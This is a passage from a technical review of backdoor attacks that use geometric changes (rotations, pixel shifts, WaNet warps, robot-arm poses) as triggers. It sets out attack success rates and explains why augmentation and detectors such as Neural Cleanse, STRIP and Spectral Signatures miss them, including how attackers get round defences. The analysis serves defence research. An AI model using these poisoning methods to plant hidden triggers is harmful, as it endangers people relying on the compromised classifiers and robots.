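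Wu and colleagues tried rotating the training images by up to 15, 30 and 45 degrees in either direction. They rotated the poison samples along with the rest, since a developer can't tell them apart. The table gives the ASR on GTSRB, in per cent, at the trigger angle for a single-class attack with a poison rate of 0.025% and a multiple-class attack with a poison rate of 1%.

| Attack | Augmentation | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
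|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class | none | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
| Single-class | ±15° | 0.00 | 65.92 | 85.92 | 89.62 |
| Single-class | ±30° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 72.59 | 97.40 |
| Single-class | ±45° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 93.70 |
| Multiple-class | none | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
| Multiple-class | ±15° | 1.09 | 59.54 | 82.42 | 82.23 |
| Multiple-class | ±30° | 0.69 | 0.98 | 52.05 | 82.28 |
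| Multiple-class | ±45° | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 73.61 |

On traffic signs, rotating the training images almost eliminates the attack if the trigger angle is within the range of those rotations, including at its edge. Outside that range, the attack still works and sometimes improves. When the developer rotates images by up to 30 degrees, the success rate of the single-class attack at 90 degrees rises from 86.29% to 97.40%. This is probably because rotation also turns each of the ten poison samples into many slightly different ones, which can help the network learn the attacker's rule more thoroughly.

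Augmentation barely reduces clean accuracy. In all the GTSRB runs that used it, accuracy stayed between 96.29% and 98.04%, against 97.68% for a classifier trained without poison or augmentation. Moderate augmentation is therefore a worthwhile precaution for traffic signs, although an attacker can get around it by choosing a larger angle. Wu and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2022 and found no standard benchmark model trained with rotation augmentation, and the augmentation methods that did use rotation went no further than 30 degrees. The VMamba networks of 2026 were also trained with rotations of up to 30 degrees by default, but this hardly affected their accuracy on images turned by 90 degrees, which was 77.82% with the augmentation and 76.44% without it.

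The defence is less reliable on faces. In a multiple-class attack on VGGFace with a poison rate of 1%, augmentation of up to 45 degrees reduced the ASR of a 45-degree trigger only from 99.70% to 58.40%, and that of a 30-degree trigger from 95.30% to 22.50%. The poison rate and angles are the same as for the traffic signs, so the difference must have another cause. It may be the small number of photographs, 100 for each person. It may also be that the augmentation software leaves black corners by default, which the triggered test images did not have. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained with one way of filling empty corners was much less accurate when tested with another. Training on correctly labelled tilted faces may therefore have helped less on the test images than the angles suggest.

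Augmentation was even less effective on the object detectors that Wu and colleagues had backdoored with tilted bottles. Poisoned detectors trained with rotations of up to 45 degrees still labelled 90.5% to 96.2% of tilted bottles as people, depending on the trigger angle. With a 15-degree trigger, augmentation also reduced the share of upright bottles detected from 69.0% to 28.3%. In the hiding attack at 15 degrees, it reduced the share of missed bottles from 84.5% to 58.7%, but a clean detector without augmentation missed only 36.4%.

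Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to augmentation rotating the bottle and the room together. A bottle that leans 30 degrees relative to its surroundings keeps that lean after the rotation, so the detector can still use the relative angle as its cue.

### Where the vulnerable angles go

The low attack success rates for angles covered by the augmentation overstate its protection, because an attacker can tilt the sign by a different angle from the one used to poison the training data. After augmentation of up to 45 degrees, the 30-degree trigger no longer worked at 30 degrees, but the range of angles that activated the backdoor moved from 25–45 degrees to 65–80 degrees, and the attack success rate still peaked at about 60%. For the 90-degree trigger, the range widened from 75–110 degrees to 60–135 degrees.

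Both changes follow roughly from the overlap between clean and poison angles, as a simplified example shows that at first ignores natural tilt. Augmentation of up to 45 degrees spreads the clean images evenly between −45 and 45 degrees, and poison samples with a 30-degree trigger evenly between −15 and 75 degrees. Where the ranges overlap, clean images outnumber poison samples by 99 to 1 at a poison rate of 1%, so the classifier learns the correct labels. Between 45 and 75 degrees there are only poison samples, so it learns the attacker's label.

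With a 90-degree trigger, augmenting the training images with rotations spreads the poisoned samples between 45 and 135 degrees. Clean images aren't rotated that far, so the backdoor still activates at 90 degrees and also activates at new angles on both sides.

The measured ranges start at 65 and 60 degrees rather than at 45, and natural tilt accounts for much of the gap. A clean image that leans by 10 degrees before augmentation can end up at 55 degrees, and clean images are so much more common that a small fraction of them can outnumber the poisoned images at that angle. With a natural spread of 5 degrees, the target class becomes the more likely label only beyond about 57 degrees, for both triggers.

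The same reasoning explains why augmentation works at the edge of its range. Clean images are about half as dense there as in the middle, but they still outnumber the poison samples by about 50 to 1.

A developer testing an augmented classifier should therefore check all angles, especially those just beyond the augmentation range. Testing only the angles used in augmentation would miss the remaining vulnerability in both of these examples.

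### Covering the full circle

Wu and colleagues report that augmenting the training images with rotations through the full 360 degrees reduces the ASR to about 0% for every trigger angle they tried. This is expected because an image rotated by an angle chosen uniformly from the full circle is equally likely to end up at any orientation, however it was tilted before. A stop sign that the attacker turned by 45 degrees becomes equivalent to an upright stop sign with the same false label. The poisoned images then amount to a few ordinary labelling errors with no shared feature to connect them.

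Wu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy with this augmentation, but they expect it to fall, particularly on traffic signs, where rotation can change the meaning. They give the example of left-turn and right-turn signs. The German "keep right" and "keep left" signs each show a straight white arrow pointing diagonally downwards on a blue disc. A quarter-turn changes one into the other, so a classifier that ignores orientation cannot tell them apart.

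Such a loss can be calculated for digits. A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, these two make up a fifth of the images, and a classifier that can't distinguish them gets at least half of those wrong, or 10% of all images. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives this minimum error. The error in the experiment was slightly lower, probably because a 9 is not an exact upside-down 6 in every font.

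In a dataset with 43 kinds of road sign, the average accuracy could hide a serious loss on two of them. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), another kind of augmentation, strong random cropping, reduced accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20% compared with milder settings, often because it made images of different classes look alike. Tests of full-circle augmentation on road signs should therefore include the accuracy for each class.

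Rotating training images can lower accuracy even when it doesn't change what the images mean, and the loss varies widely between experiments. Full-circle augmentation lowered VMamba's accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from scratch on nine datasets and found that random quarter-turns lowered its accuracy by 7.71 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.1 points on photographs of aircraft, but only 0.5 on photographs of food and 0.7 on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues lost ten points by combining rotations of up to 30 degrees with small shifts. They avoided the loss by trying ten random changes to each training image and using the one the network handled worst, which gave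 76.14% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 75.96% for ordinary training.

### Networks with rotation built in

A developer can also build the symmetry into the network. In a rotation-equivariant network, turning the image changes the internal features in a predictable way. Hölzl and colleagues arranged the features of ConvNeXt in four groups, one for each quarter-turn, so that the groups change places when the image turns.

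An equivariant network can still have a rotation backdoor. If the last layer can distinguish the groups, it can detect the image's orientation and associate an orientation with the target class. To make the network invariant, the developer has to combine the groups in a way that discards their order. Hölzl and colleagues built both versions, and the one that kept orientation was more accurate by 4.97 points on average. The invariant version, which would resist a backdoor at 90 degrees, still beat the ordinary ConvNeXt on eight of the nine datasets.

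That advantage may not carry over to networks pre-trained on ImageNet, as many are in practice. With pre-training, the version that kept orientation fell 2.84 points behind the ordinary network. Hölzl and colleagues report no results for a pre-trained invariant version.

These networks are exactly invariant only to quarter-turns. The equivariant version of VMamba classified 88.54% of images correctly at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees without rotation augmentation, and it was more accurate than the ordinary version even on upright images. But it isn't guaranteed to be invariant to rotations of 30 or 45 degrees, where most of Wu and colleagues' successful triggers lie.

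Combining a network that ignores quarter-turns with augmentation of up to 45 degrees should leave no range of angles available to the backdoor, because every angle lies within 45 degrees of a quarter-turn. For example, the network would treat an image tilted by 70 degrees like one tilted by −20 degrees, which the augmentation covers. This is a prediction, since neither study of equivariant networks trained on poisoned data. The combined approach would also confuse "keep left" with "keep right", as full-circle augmentation does.

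Rotating a whole image is also different from rotating an object within it. A network can classify a photograph the same way at every angle and still detect that a sign is tilted relative to its post. The poisoned traffic-sign images of Wu and colleagues lacked this cue because the attack rotated the background along with the sign. An attacker who pasted tilted signs into upright scenes, as Wu and colleagues did with bottles, might plant a backdoor that survives even training on images rotated through all angles.

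## Which other geometric changes have served as triggers?

A shift of the whole picture, a slight warp and the starting pose of a robot arm have all worked as triggers. In tests on traffic signs, shifts and warps activated the backdoor on more than 98% of images. Flipping, shrinking or shifting a test image often stops a patch of pixels from activating a backdoor, and some of the researchers behind that defence then used the shift itself as a trigger. Shifts and warps are harder to use on real objects than rotation is. Work on them also usually assumes an attacker who can edit the whole dataset or run the training, while Wu and colleagues' attacker only adds a few images.

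### Moving the picture as a defence

Many early attacks put the same patch in the same place on every image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the patch's position matters. Two convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the training images poisoned, using a square three pixels wide as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels on the test images reduced the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not.

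A defender who doesn't know where a trigger patch is can still move it by moving the whole image. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with test images before they reach the classifier. Flip mirrors the image from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and places it randomly within a black frame of the original size. Neither needs clean images or access to the network's parameters, so *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a 2021 workshop paper on the same defence, recommends such transformations to people who use someone else's model over the internet.

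The table shows the ASR in per cent on VGG-19, one of the two networks. The blended attack mixes a faint version of the square into the image, and the label-consistent attack is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. In the rows marked "moved", the attacker also randomly flipped and shrank the poison samples during training.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
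|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Label-consistent | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| BadNets, moved | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended, moved | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Label-consistent, moved | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Flip does nothing against the label-consistent attack because that attack's trigger looks the same when mirrored. Flip also suits CIFAR-10 better than traffic signs, since mirroring can turn a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. ShrinkPad by four pixels works against all three standard attacks, but it lowers the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%.

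An attacker can easily get around both defences, as the lower half of the table shows. A network trained on the patch in many positions and sizes still recognises it after the defender moves it. This training also helps when the trigger is photographed, since it rarely appears at exactly the size and place used in training. Li and colleagues printed a few triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The strengthened BadNets attack succeeded on every photograph they show, while the standard attack succeeded on none. *DETOUR* likewise trains a detector on many views of its trigger, a mug.

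Recent tests of ShrinkPad are less favourable. In *Lite-BD* (2026), it reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 only to 49.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 69.9%. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) found that it was fast, at 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, but that its results varied substantially between attacks and datasets.

The order of operations in training may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues shifted their training images at random before they added the trigger, so the patch always stayed in the same place. A developer who downloads poisoned images and then crops them at random also moves the patch, and strengthens the attack without knowing it. If this explanation is right, ShrinkPad is least reliable against an attacker who only supplies data. The order wouldn't explain the loss of clean accuracy, so the settings probably differed as well.

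### Turning the defence into an attack

BATT also has a version in which the trigger is a shift instead of a 16-degree rotation. Xu and colleagues shift the poisoned images 6 pixels to the right in a frame 32 pixels wide. They shift the remaining images by random amounts of up to 3 pixels in either direction and keep the correct labels, just as they rotate them by up to 10 degrees in the rotation version.

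These extra changes narrow the rule the network learns. If every clean image were centred, "off-centre" would separate poisoned from clean samples just as well as "6 pixels to the right", and the network could lower its loss with either rule. A developer might then discover the backdoor by testing any badly framed picture. Correctly labelled images that are 1 to 3 pixels off-centre raise the loss of the broader rule, because it misclassifies them.

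With a poison rate of 5%, the shift trigger had an ASR of 99.66% on CIFAR-10 and 99.92% on GTSRB, almost the same as the rotation version. Clean accuracy was 91.74% and 96.77%, less than one percentage point below the accuracy without an attack. BadNets reached an ASR of 97.24% and 94.79% in the same tests. As with Wu and colleagues' attacks, a change that is too small lowers both the ASR and clean accuracy.

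Xu and colleagues report that the ASR drops significantly when they change the angle or shift at test time, although values close to the chosen one still often work. They leave this to future work. The rotation backdoors of Wu and colleagues work over a much broader range of angles, from 25 to 45 degrees for a 30-degree trigger, because their attacker adds no correctly labelled images to limit it. BATT's extra images probably limit the range mainly from below, because none is rotated by more than 10 degrees. Apart from a few naturally tilted signs, the training set has no correctly labelled images at 20 or 25 degrees to counter the attacker's rule. An attacker who wanted a sharp upper limit would also have to add correctly labelled images at larger angles.

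Xu and colleagues did not test BATT against Flip or ShrinkPad, the defenses that prompted it. ShrinkPad doesn't change an image's angle, so it should have little effect on the rotation trigger. Flip turns a 16-degree left tilt into a 16-degree right tilt, which is rare in the training set, so its effect is hard to predict. Four-pixel ShrinkPad would change a 6-pixel shift to between about 3 and 7 pixels, which should weaken the shift trigger without reliably disabling it.

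Ordinary data augmentation may be a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues followed a common recipe for CIFAR-10 that moves each training image by up to 4 pixels in any direction. Clean images that BATT has already shifted by up to 3 pixels can therefore end up 7 pixels off-centre. If all shifts are equally likely, clean images shifted by 6 pixels would outnumber poison samples at that position by about five to one, and only shifts of 8 to 10 pixels would still clearly indicate the target class. This calculation ignores the blank strip that a shift leaves at the edge of the frame, which a network could use as a separate cue.

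Xu and colleagues tested defences that inspect or repair a trained model. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes the model assign any image to a given class, recovered the white square of BadNets but found only meaningless patterns for BATT. Further training had little effect on the ASR, even after 30 passes through the data. Neural attention distillation, which retrains a network to remove backdoors, lowered the ASR of BadNets to 0.21% but left both versions of BATT at 99.99%. The most effective repair still left an ASR of 61.97% for rotation and 64.48% for shifts.

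Some newer defences catch BATT. *IBD-PSC* (2024) proposes a run-time detector that scales up parameters in the network's later layers and checks whether the prediction's confidence stays high, as it tends to for triggered images. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 against BATT on CIFAR-10, where 1 means perfect separation of triggered and clean images and 0.5 is chance. STRIP, an older detector that overlays other pictures on the incoming one, reached 0.449. STRIP and Neural Cleanse probably perform poorly on BATT because they make assumptions about what a trigger looks like, and a detector without those assumptions can do much better.

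### Bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a warp so slight that people often miss it. A warping field gives, for each pixel of the new image, the position in the original from which to take its colour. The attacker generates one field at random and applies it to every triggered image:

$$M = \phi\Big(\uparrow\big(\psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s\big)\Big)$$

The innermost term is a random horizontal and vertical displacement for each point on a coarse $k$ by $k$ grid. The function $\psi$ divides these displacements by their average size, and $s$ sets the strength. The arrow stands for smooth interpolation from the grid to every pixel, and $\phi$ keeps the positions inside the frame so that no black edges appear. Nguyen and Tran use a 4 by 4 grid and a strength of 0.5, which on the most natural reading moves the grid points by about half a pixel in each direction.

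A warp moves what is already in the picture without adding anything. Nguyen and Tran argue that people are good at noticing something that doesn't belong but bad at noticing small changes of shape. To test this, they explained the attack to 40 people and asked each to judge whether 50 traffic-sign images, half of them warped, were genuine. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% of the triggered images from four other attacks. The most obvious warps bent the edge of a sign or made a round sign slightly uneven.

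The participants still recognised 61.4% of the warped images, so someone looking for the trigger can often spot it. But they also flagged 17.4% of the clean images. In a dataset of 1,000 images with 50 poisoned samples, an inspector with these error rates would flag about 196 images, only about 31 of them poisoned.

Nguyen and Tran considered using rotation and perspective changes as triggers but rejected them, because cameras produce such changes naturally and a transformed picture may look just like a clean one taken from another viewpoint. This concern is consistent with the weak results Wu and colleagues got at 15 degrees, but it matters less at steep angles. It applies more to size and perspective, which change whenever the photographer moves.

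Nguyen and Tran first trained networks on only clean and warped images. The attack succeeded, but the networks had learned to recognise small traces in individual pixels rather than the warp, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors. They therefore added a "noise mode" to training, in which 10% of the images get the attacker's warp and the target label, and another 20% get a randomly altered warp and keep their correct labels. BATT later used randomly transformed images for the same purpose. With noise mode, the ASR was 99.55% on CIFAR-10 and 98.78% on GTSRB, with clean accuracy of 94.15% and 98.97%. Images with an altered warp were still classified correctly 93.55% and 98.01% of the time, so the backdoor responds to one particular warping field. The attack worked about equally well with eight other random fields on CIFAR-10.

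In its original form, WaNet requires an attacker who trains the network, chooses anew how to alter each image during training, and then delivers the finished model. But an attacker can also prepare a fixed set of altered images with labels and add it to a dataset. *PSBD* (2024) uses a version with extra warped images that keep their true labels. The attack may be weaker under other conditions. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, with half the original poison rate, WaNet reached 96.81% on CIFAR-10 but only 67.66% on GTSRB. Defences against "WaNet" may therefore have been tested on attacks of quite different strength.

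The warp still works as a trigger when a camera photographs the warped image on a screen. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images, recaptured them with a phone and got an ASR of 96%. This is weaker evidence for an attack on the street than the outdoor tests of a tilted stop sign, because software had already warped the images before they were displayed. To use a real sign, an attacker would have to make a bent one and rely on the camera framing it so that the warp fell in the right place.

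### Point clouds, viewpoints and poses

Rotation triggers also work on 3D data. *PointBA* (2021) reports that rotating a point cloud (a set of points measured on an object's surface) by as little as 5 degrees around one axis can trigger a backdoor. *Be Careful with Rotation* (2022) extends the attack to surfaces made of connected polygons. But developers commonly rotate 3D training data at random, and *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) argues that this erases PointBA's rotation trigger, for the same reason that augmentation weakens rotation triggers in images.

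Viewpoint can be a trigger in software that builds 3D scenes from photographs. *GaussTrap* (2025) describes an earlier attack, IPA-NeRF, that poisons the input data so that the scene shows false content when a user looks from a viewpoint the attacker chose.

Geometric changes can also serve as triggers in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes using the state of an ordinary object as the trigger, such as an upside-down cup, which amounts to a 180-degree rotation of one object in the scene. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, use the starting pose of the robot arm, given by the angles of its six joints. They argue that a pose is more reliable than a visible object, whose appearance changes with light, viewpoint and background.

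As with a trigger angle, a large change of pose looks strange, and a model may fail to learn a small one. Guo and colleagues search for a good compromise with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It scores each pose by how well a stand-in model learns the harmful behaviour, how well that model still performs from the normal pose, and how far the pose is from the normal one. The attacker poisons only the data used to adapt a model to its workplace, and doesn't need to know which model it is.

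The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and five tasks with a real arm. It counts as a success if the robot fails its task, for example by dropping an object, which is easier to achieve than making a classifier give one particular answer. A clean model might also fail from an unfamiliar pose, although Guo and colleagues say that models not trained on the poisoned data show no such response. The attacker also needs someone to put the arm in the trigger pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician. The model receives the joint angles as numbers in addition to an image of the arm, so defences that only process the image can miss the trigger. Image compression did not stop the attack.

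### How the triggers compare

A large rotation is the most practical of these triggers for an attacker who can add only a few images and wants to use a real object. A warp is better suited to an attacker who can upload edited images and wants them to pass a quick look. A shift works less well for traffic signs and faces, because many systems first find the object and crop the image around it, which would put the object back in the centre.

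| Trigger | Visibility to a person | Use with physical objects | Precision required | Training access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° or more | Obvious, but can look accidental | Worked on a real stop sign outdoors | Low: a range of 20° or more | Add a few mislabelled images |
| Rotation by 16° (BATT) | Slight tilt | Worked on a few photographed signs | Moderate: close to the set angle | Edit the whole dataset |
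| Shift by 6 pixels (BATT) | Off-centre picture | Not tested; cropping would undo it | Moderate: close to the set shift | Edit the whole dataset |
| Warp (WaNet) | Hard to see, even for people told about it | Worked on pictures shown on a screen | High: one particular field | Control training, or add warped images with false and true labels |
| Robot arm's starting pose | Small change of posture | Worked on a real arm | Six joint angles, which someone must set | Poison the data used to adapt the model |

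The visibility column describes how visible each trigger is at the moment of attack. In the training set, the false labels of the poisoned samples may be easier to notice than a tilt, shift or warp.

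## Why do standard detectors miss rotated poison samples?

Standard detectors rely on assumptions about what a trigger looks like or how it affects the network, and rotation doesn't reliably fit those assumptions. When Wu and colleagues tested four well-known detectors on rotated traffic signs and faces, Neural Cleanse never flagged a backdoor, and STRIP did no better than chance. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering sometimes caught nearly all the poison samples and sometimes none, even with the same data and settings. They also discarded between 14% and 40% of the clean images.

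Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defences often leave their assumptions about triggers unstated. A detector can look general because it has only been tested on triggers that fit those assumptions.

### The test on rotated signs and faces

Wu and colleagues used trigger angles of 45 and 90 degrees. The poison rate was 0.30% on GTSRB, or about 118 rotated signs, and 0.10% on the YouTube faces, or ten rotated photographs. These were the lowest rates they had used for multiple-class attacks. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 61% and 66% on the signs and about 95% on the faces.

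For Neural Cleanse, the table gives the anomaly index, where a value above 2 indicates a backdoor. For the other detectors, it gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, both as percentages.

| Dataset | Trigger angle | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 45° | 1.01 | 9.65 / 10.00 | 76.75 / 17.80 | 79.82 / 39.91 |
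| GTSRB | 90° | 1.03 | 10.47 / 10.00 | 74.70 / 17.81 | 59.49 / 38.35 |
| YouTube Faces | 45° | 0.09 | 1.96 / 10.00 | 4.00 / 15.01 | 76.00 / 13.98 |
| YouTube Faces | 90° | 0.72 | 0.00 / 10.00 | 40.00 / 14.97 | 40.00 / 13.94 |

A detector that flagged images at random would have equal detection and false positive rates. A detection rate of 10% is therefore no better than chance if the detector also flags 10% of the clean images.

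### Neural Cleanse looks for a patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) inspects a trained model, on the reasoning that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class. It normally takes a large change to the images to make a model classify every kind of traffic sign as "speed limit 20". If the model has a backdoor triggered by a small square, pasting in the square is enough.

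The detector takes each class $t$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $f$ is the model and $y_t$ is the label of class $t$. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image the same size as $x$. The mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, from 0, which keeps the original colour, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern's colour. The sum of the mask's values, $|m|$, measures the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that size. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that $f$ assigns more than 99% of the patched images to class $t$.

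Once every class has a patch, the detector compares the patches' sizes. It divides each size's distance from the median by the typical distance to get an anomaly index. If the sizes followed a bell curve, a patch with an index above 2 would have a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The detector flags a class as the target of a backdoor if its patch has an index above 2 and is smaller than the median.

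This worked well on the triggers Wang and colleagues considered, which covered 1% to 7% of the image. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models had one below 2. On GTSRB, the trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a patch of size 14.71 in the same place.

No single mask and pattern can reproduce a rotation. The formula leaves an image unchanged where the mask is 0 and gives every image the same fixed colour where it is 1. Rotation moves each image's own pixels to new places, so the change covers nearly the whole frame and differs from one image to the next. The search still returns a patch for the target class, but there is no reason for that patch to be smaller than those of other classes. Wu and colleagues found nothing that looked like a trigger in the reconstructed patterns, and the same was true of BATT.

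Neural Cleanse can also miss patch triggers, the kind it was designed to find. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), its search can get stuck in a poor solution. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a patch for the class "airplane" that resembled an actual airplane. Such a patch can make even a model without a backdoor predict "airplane".

A much simpler option for a defender who suspects a rotation trigger is to test the model on clean images rotated through all angles. If the model's errors start to concentrate on one label at a particular angle, that suggests which label and angle to look for in the training set. But the defender has to guess the type of trigger in advance, and this test would miss a warp or a patch.

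### STRIP blends the trigger away

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks images one at a time while the classifier is in use. An attacker benefits from a trigger that works on any picture, but STRIP uses that same property to detect the attack. If a yellow square makes the classifier read any sign as a speed-limit sign, it should still do so after someone alters the rest of the picture.

The detector makes $N$ copies of an incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image and passes the blends to the classifier. It then calculates the average entropy of the answers:

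$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. Entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and it is highest when the classifier spreads the probability evenly. A blend of two clean pictures tends to leave the classifier uncertain. If the entropy stays low however the image is disturbed, something in the image is probably overriding its content.

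Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, using a square in the corner as the trigger and 7 as the target class. The classifier's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but it classified every blend as 7 when the same 8 carried the square. In their tests on three datasets, with a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of the triggered images overall.

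STRIP blends the image it is testing with other pictures, and it can detect a trigger only if the trigger survives the blending. A bright square in a corner usually does, because the other picture seldom has anything there that obscures it. Blending a stop sign tilted by 45 degrees with an upright sign produces edges at both angles. Wu and colleagues suspect that this corrupts the rotation so badly that the trigger loses its effect and the classifier's answer changes. It shouldn't matter in itself that rotation affects the whole picture, since Gao and colleagues say that STRIP is insensitive to the size of the trigger, which they present as an advantage over Neural Cleanse.

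Their results fit this explanation. They set the threshold so that STRIP discarded 10% of the clean images. On traffic signs it caught about 10% of the rotated images, no better than chance. On faces it caught 1.96% at 45 degrees and none at 90, so rotated faces were less likely than clean ones to have low entropy. The paper's text describes the rotated faces as having lower entropy than the clean ones, but the histogram caption describes them as having higher entropy, and only the caption fits the detection rates.

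STRIP also did no better than chance against BATT, so its failure is unlikely to be specific to Wu and colleagues' setup. A single-class attack should be even harder for STRIP to detect, because only tilted stop signs trigger the backdoor, and blending obscures both the tilt and the sign.

### Spectral Signatures and the main direction of variation

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering search the training set for poison samples. The defender trains a model on the suspect data as usual, then examines the latent representations of each class. Both detectors assume latent separation, meaning that the poison samples form their own group within the target class.

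*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect a network to represent poison samples differently from clean images in the target class. A trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so the network may learn to represent it with an excessively strong signal. The network can also fit the poison samples with a separate rule that ignores the content of the picture, so it need not represent them like the clean images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still uses this idea for models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it for federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without pooling their data.

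Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, calculate the average latent representation $\bar h$ of each class and the direction $v$ in which the class varies most. Each sample then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i) - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. If the poison samples are far enough from the clean ones, the direction from one group to the other becomes the main direction of variation, and the poison samples lie at the far end of it. In one example from CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled planes to the "bird" class raised the singular value of the main direction, which measures its strength, from 1,194 to 1,613. The singular value of the second direction rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

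Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be told apart in this way if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average representations of the groups, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison samples in the class. The fewer the poison samples, the further apart the groups must be. With ten poisoned photographs among 100 clean ones, the distance has to be about 8 times $\sigma$. For the four rotated stop signs of the smallest single-class attack, in a class of average size, it would have to be about 37 times $\sigma$. The method can still work when the distance is smaller, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to make it tight. But the proof promises little against an attacker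 who needs only a handful of images.

If clean photographs of a person differ mainly in lighting or expression, that difference may become the main direction of variation, and the highest scores then go to unusual clean photographs. Something like this may have happened in the face test with 45-degree rotations, where Spectral Signatures flagged 15% of the clean photographs but only 4% of the rotated ones. It did much better on the traffic signs, catching about 75% of the poison samples at both angles.

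### Why so many clean images go too

The high false positive rate of Spectral Signatures follows from its removal rule. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the published algorithm removes samples from every class, and from each it takes 1.5 times the largest number of poison samples that the defender expects. If the expected number is the true one, a dataset with $C$ classes and a poison rate of $\rho$ loses a share of about

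$$1.5 \times C \times \rho$$

For 100 people and a poison rate of 0.1%, this rule removes 15% of the data, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues report. For 43 types of traffic sign and a poison rate of 0.3%, it removes 19.4%, slightly more than the reported 17.8%. Some signs have only a few hundred images in GTSRB, so an implementation that never removed more than half of a class would explain the gap. The rule also fits the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues. With ten classes and 150 poison samples, it should remove about 4.5% of the data, and the measured false positive rates were between 4.2% and 4.5%.

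The number of clean images discarded grows with the number of classes, even though all the poison samples are in one class. With 1,000 classes and a poison rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 150%, so the rule would require removing more images than the dataset contains. The close match on the faces also suggests that Wu and colleagues gave the detector the true number of poison samples. A real defender would have to guess that number, and guessing high to be cautious would mean discarding even more clean images.

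Filtering removed three quarters of the poisoned traffic signs, but roughly 30 rotated signs remained. Because of these, the attack success rate after retraining was still about 42%, only about a third lower than before filtering.

On the faces at 90 degrees, the average ASR after filtering was about 57%, but each model probably had either a fully working backdoor or none. Spectral Signatures found no poison samples in three of five runs, and it must have found all ten in the other two, since the average detection rate was 40%. Three models with the undefended ASR of 95.9% and two with an ASR near zero would average 57.5%.

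### Activation Clustering and the random seed

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the same separation without singling out one direction. Their method uses a standard clustering algorithm to group each class's latent representations by similarity, without knowing which samples are poisoned. If a class appears to contain two distinct groups, the defender treats one as suspect and removes it.

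Activation Clustering assumes that poisoning is the most important difference within the target class and that clean classes have no comparable split. The second assumption is doubtful for GTSRB, where the method discarded 38% to 40% of the clean images, or more than 15,000 photographs, to remove about 70 to 95 poison samples. Traffic signs photographed in sunshine and in shade may well form separate groups. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method never discarded more than 7.1% of the clean images, so the false positive rate evidently depends heavily on the dataset and the rule for choosing suspect groups.

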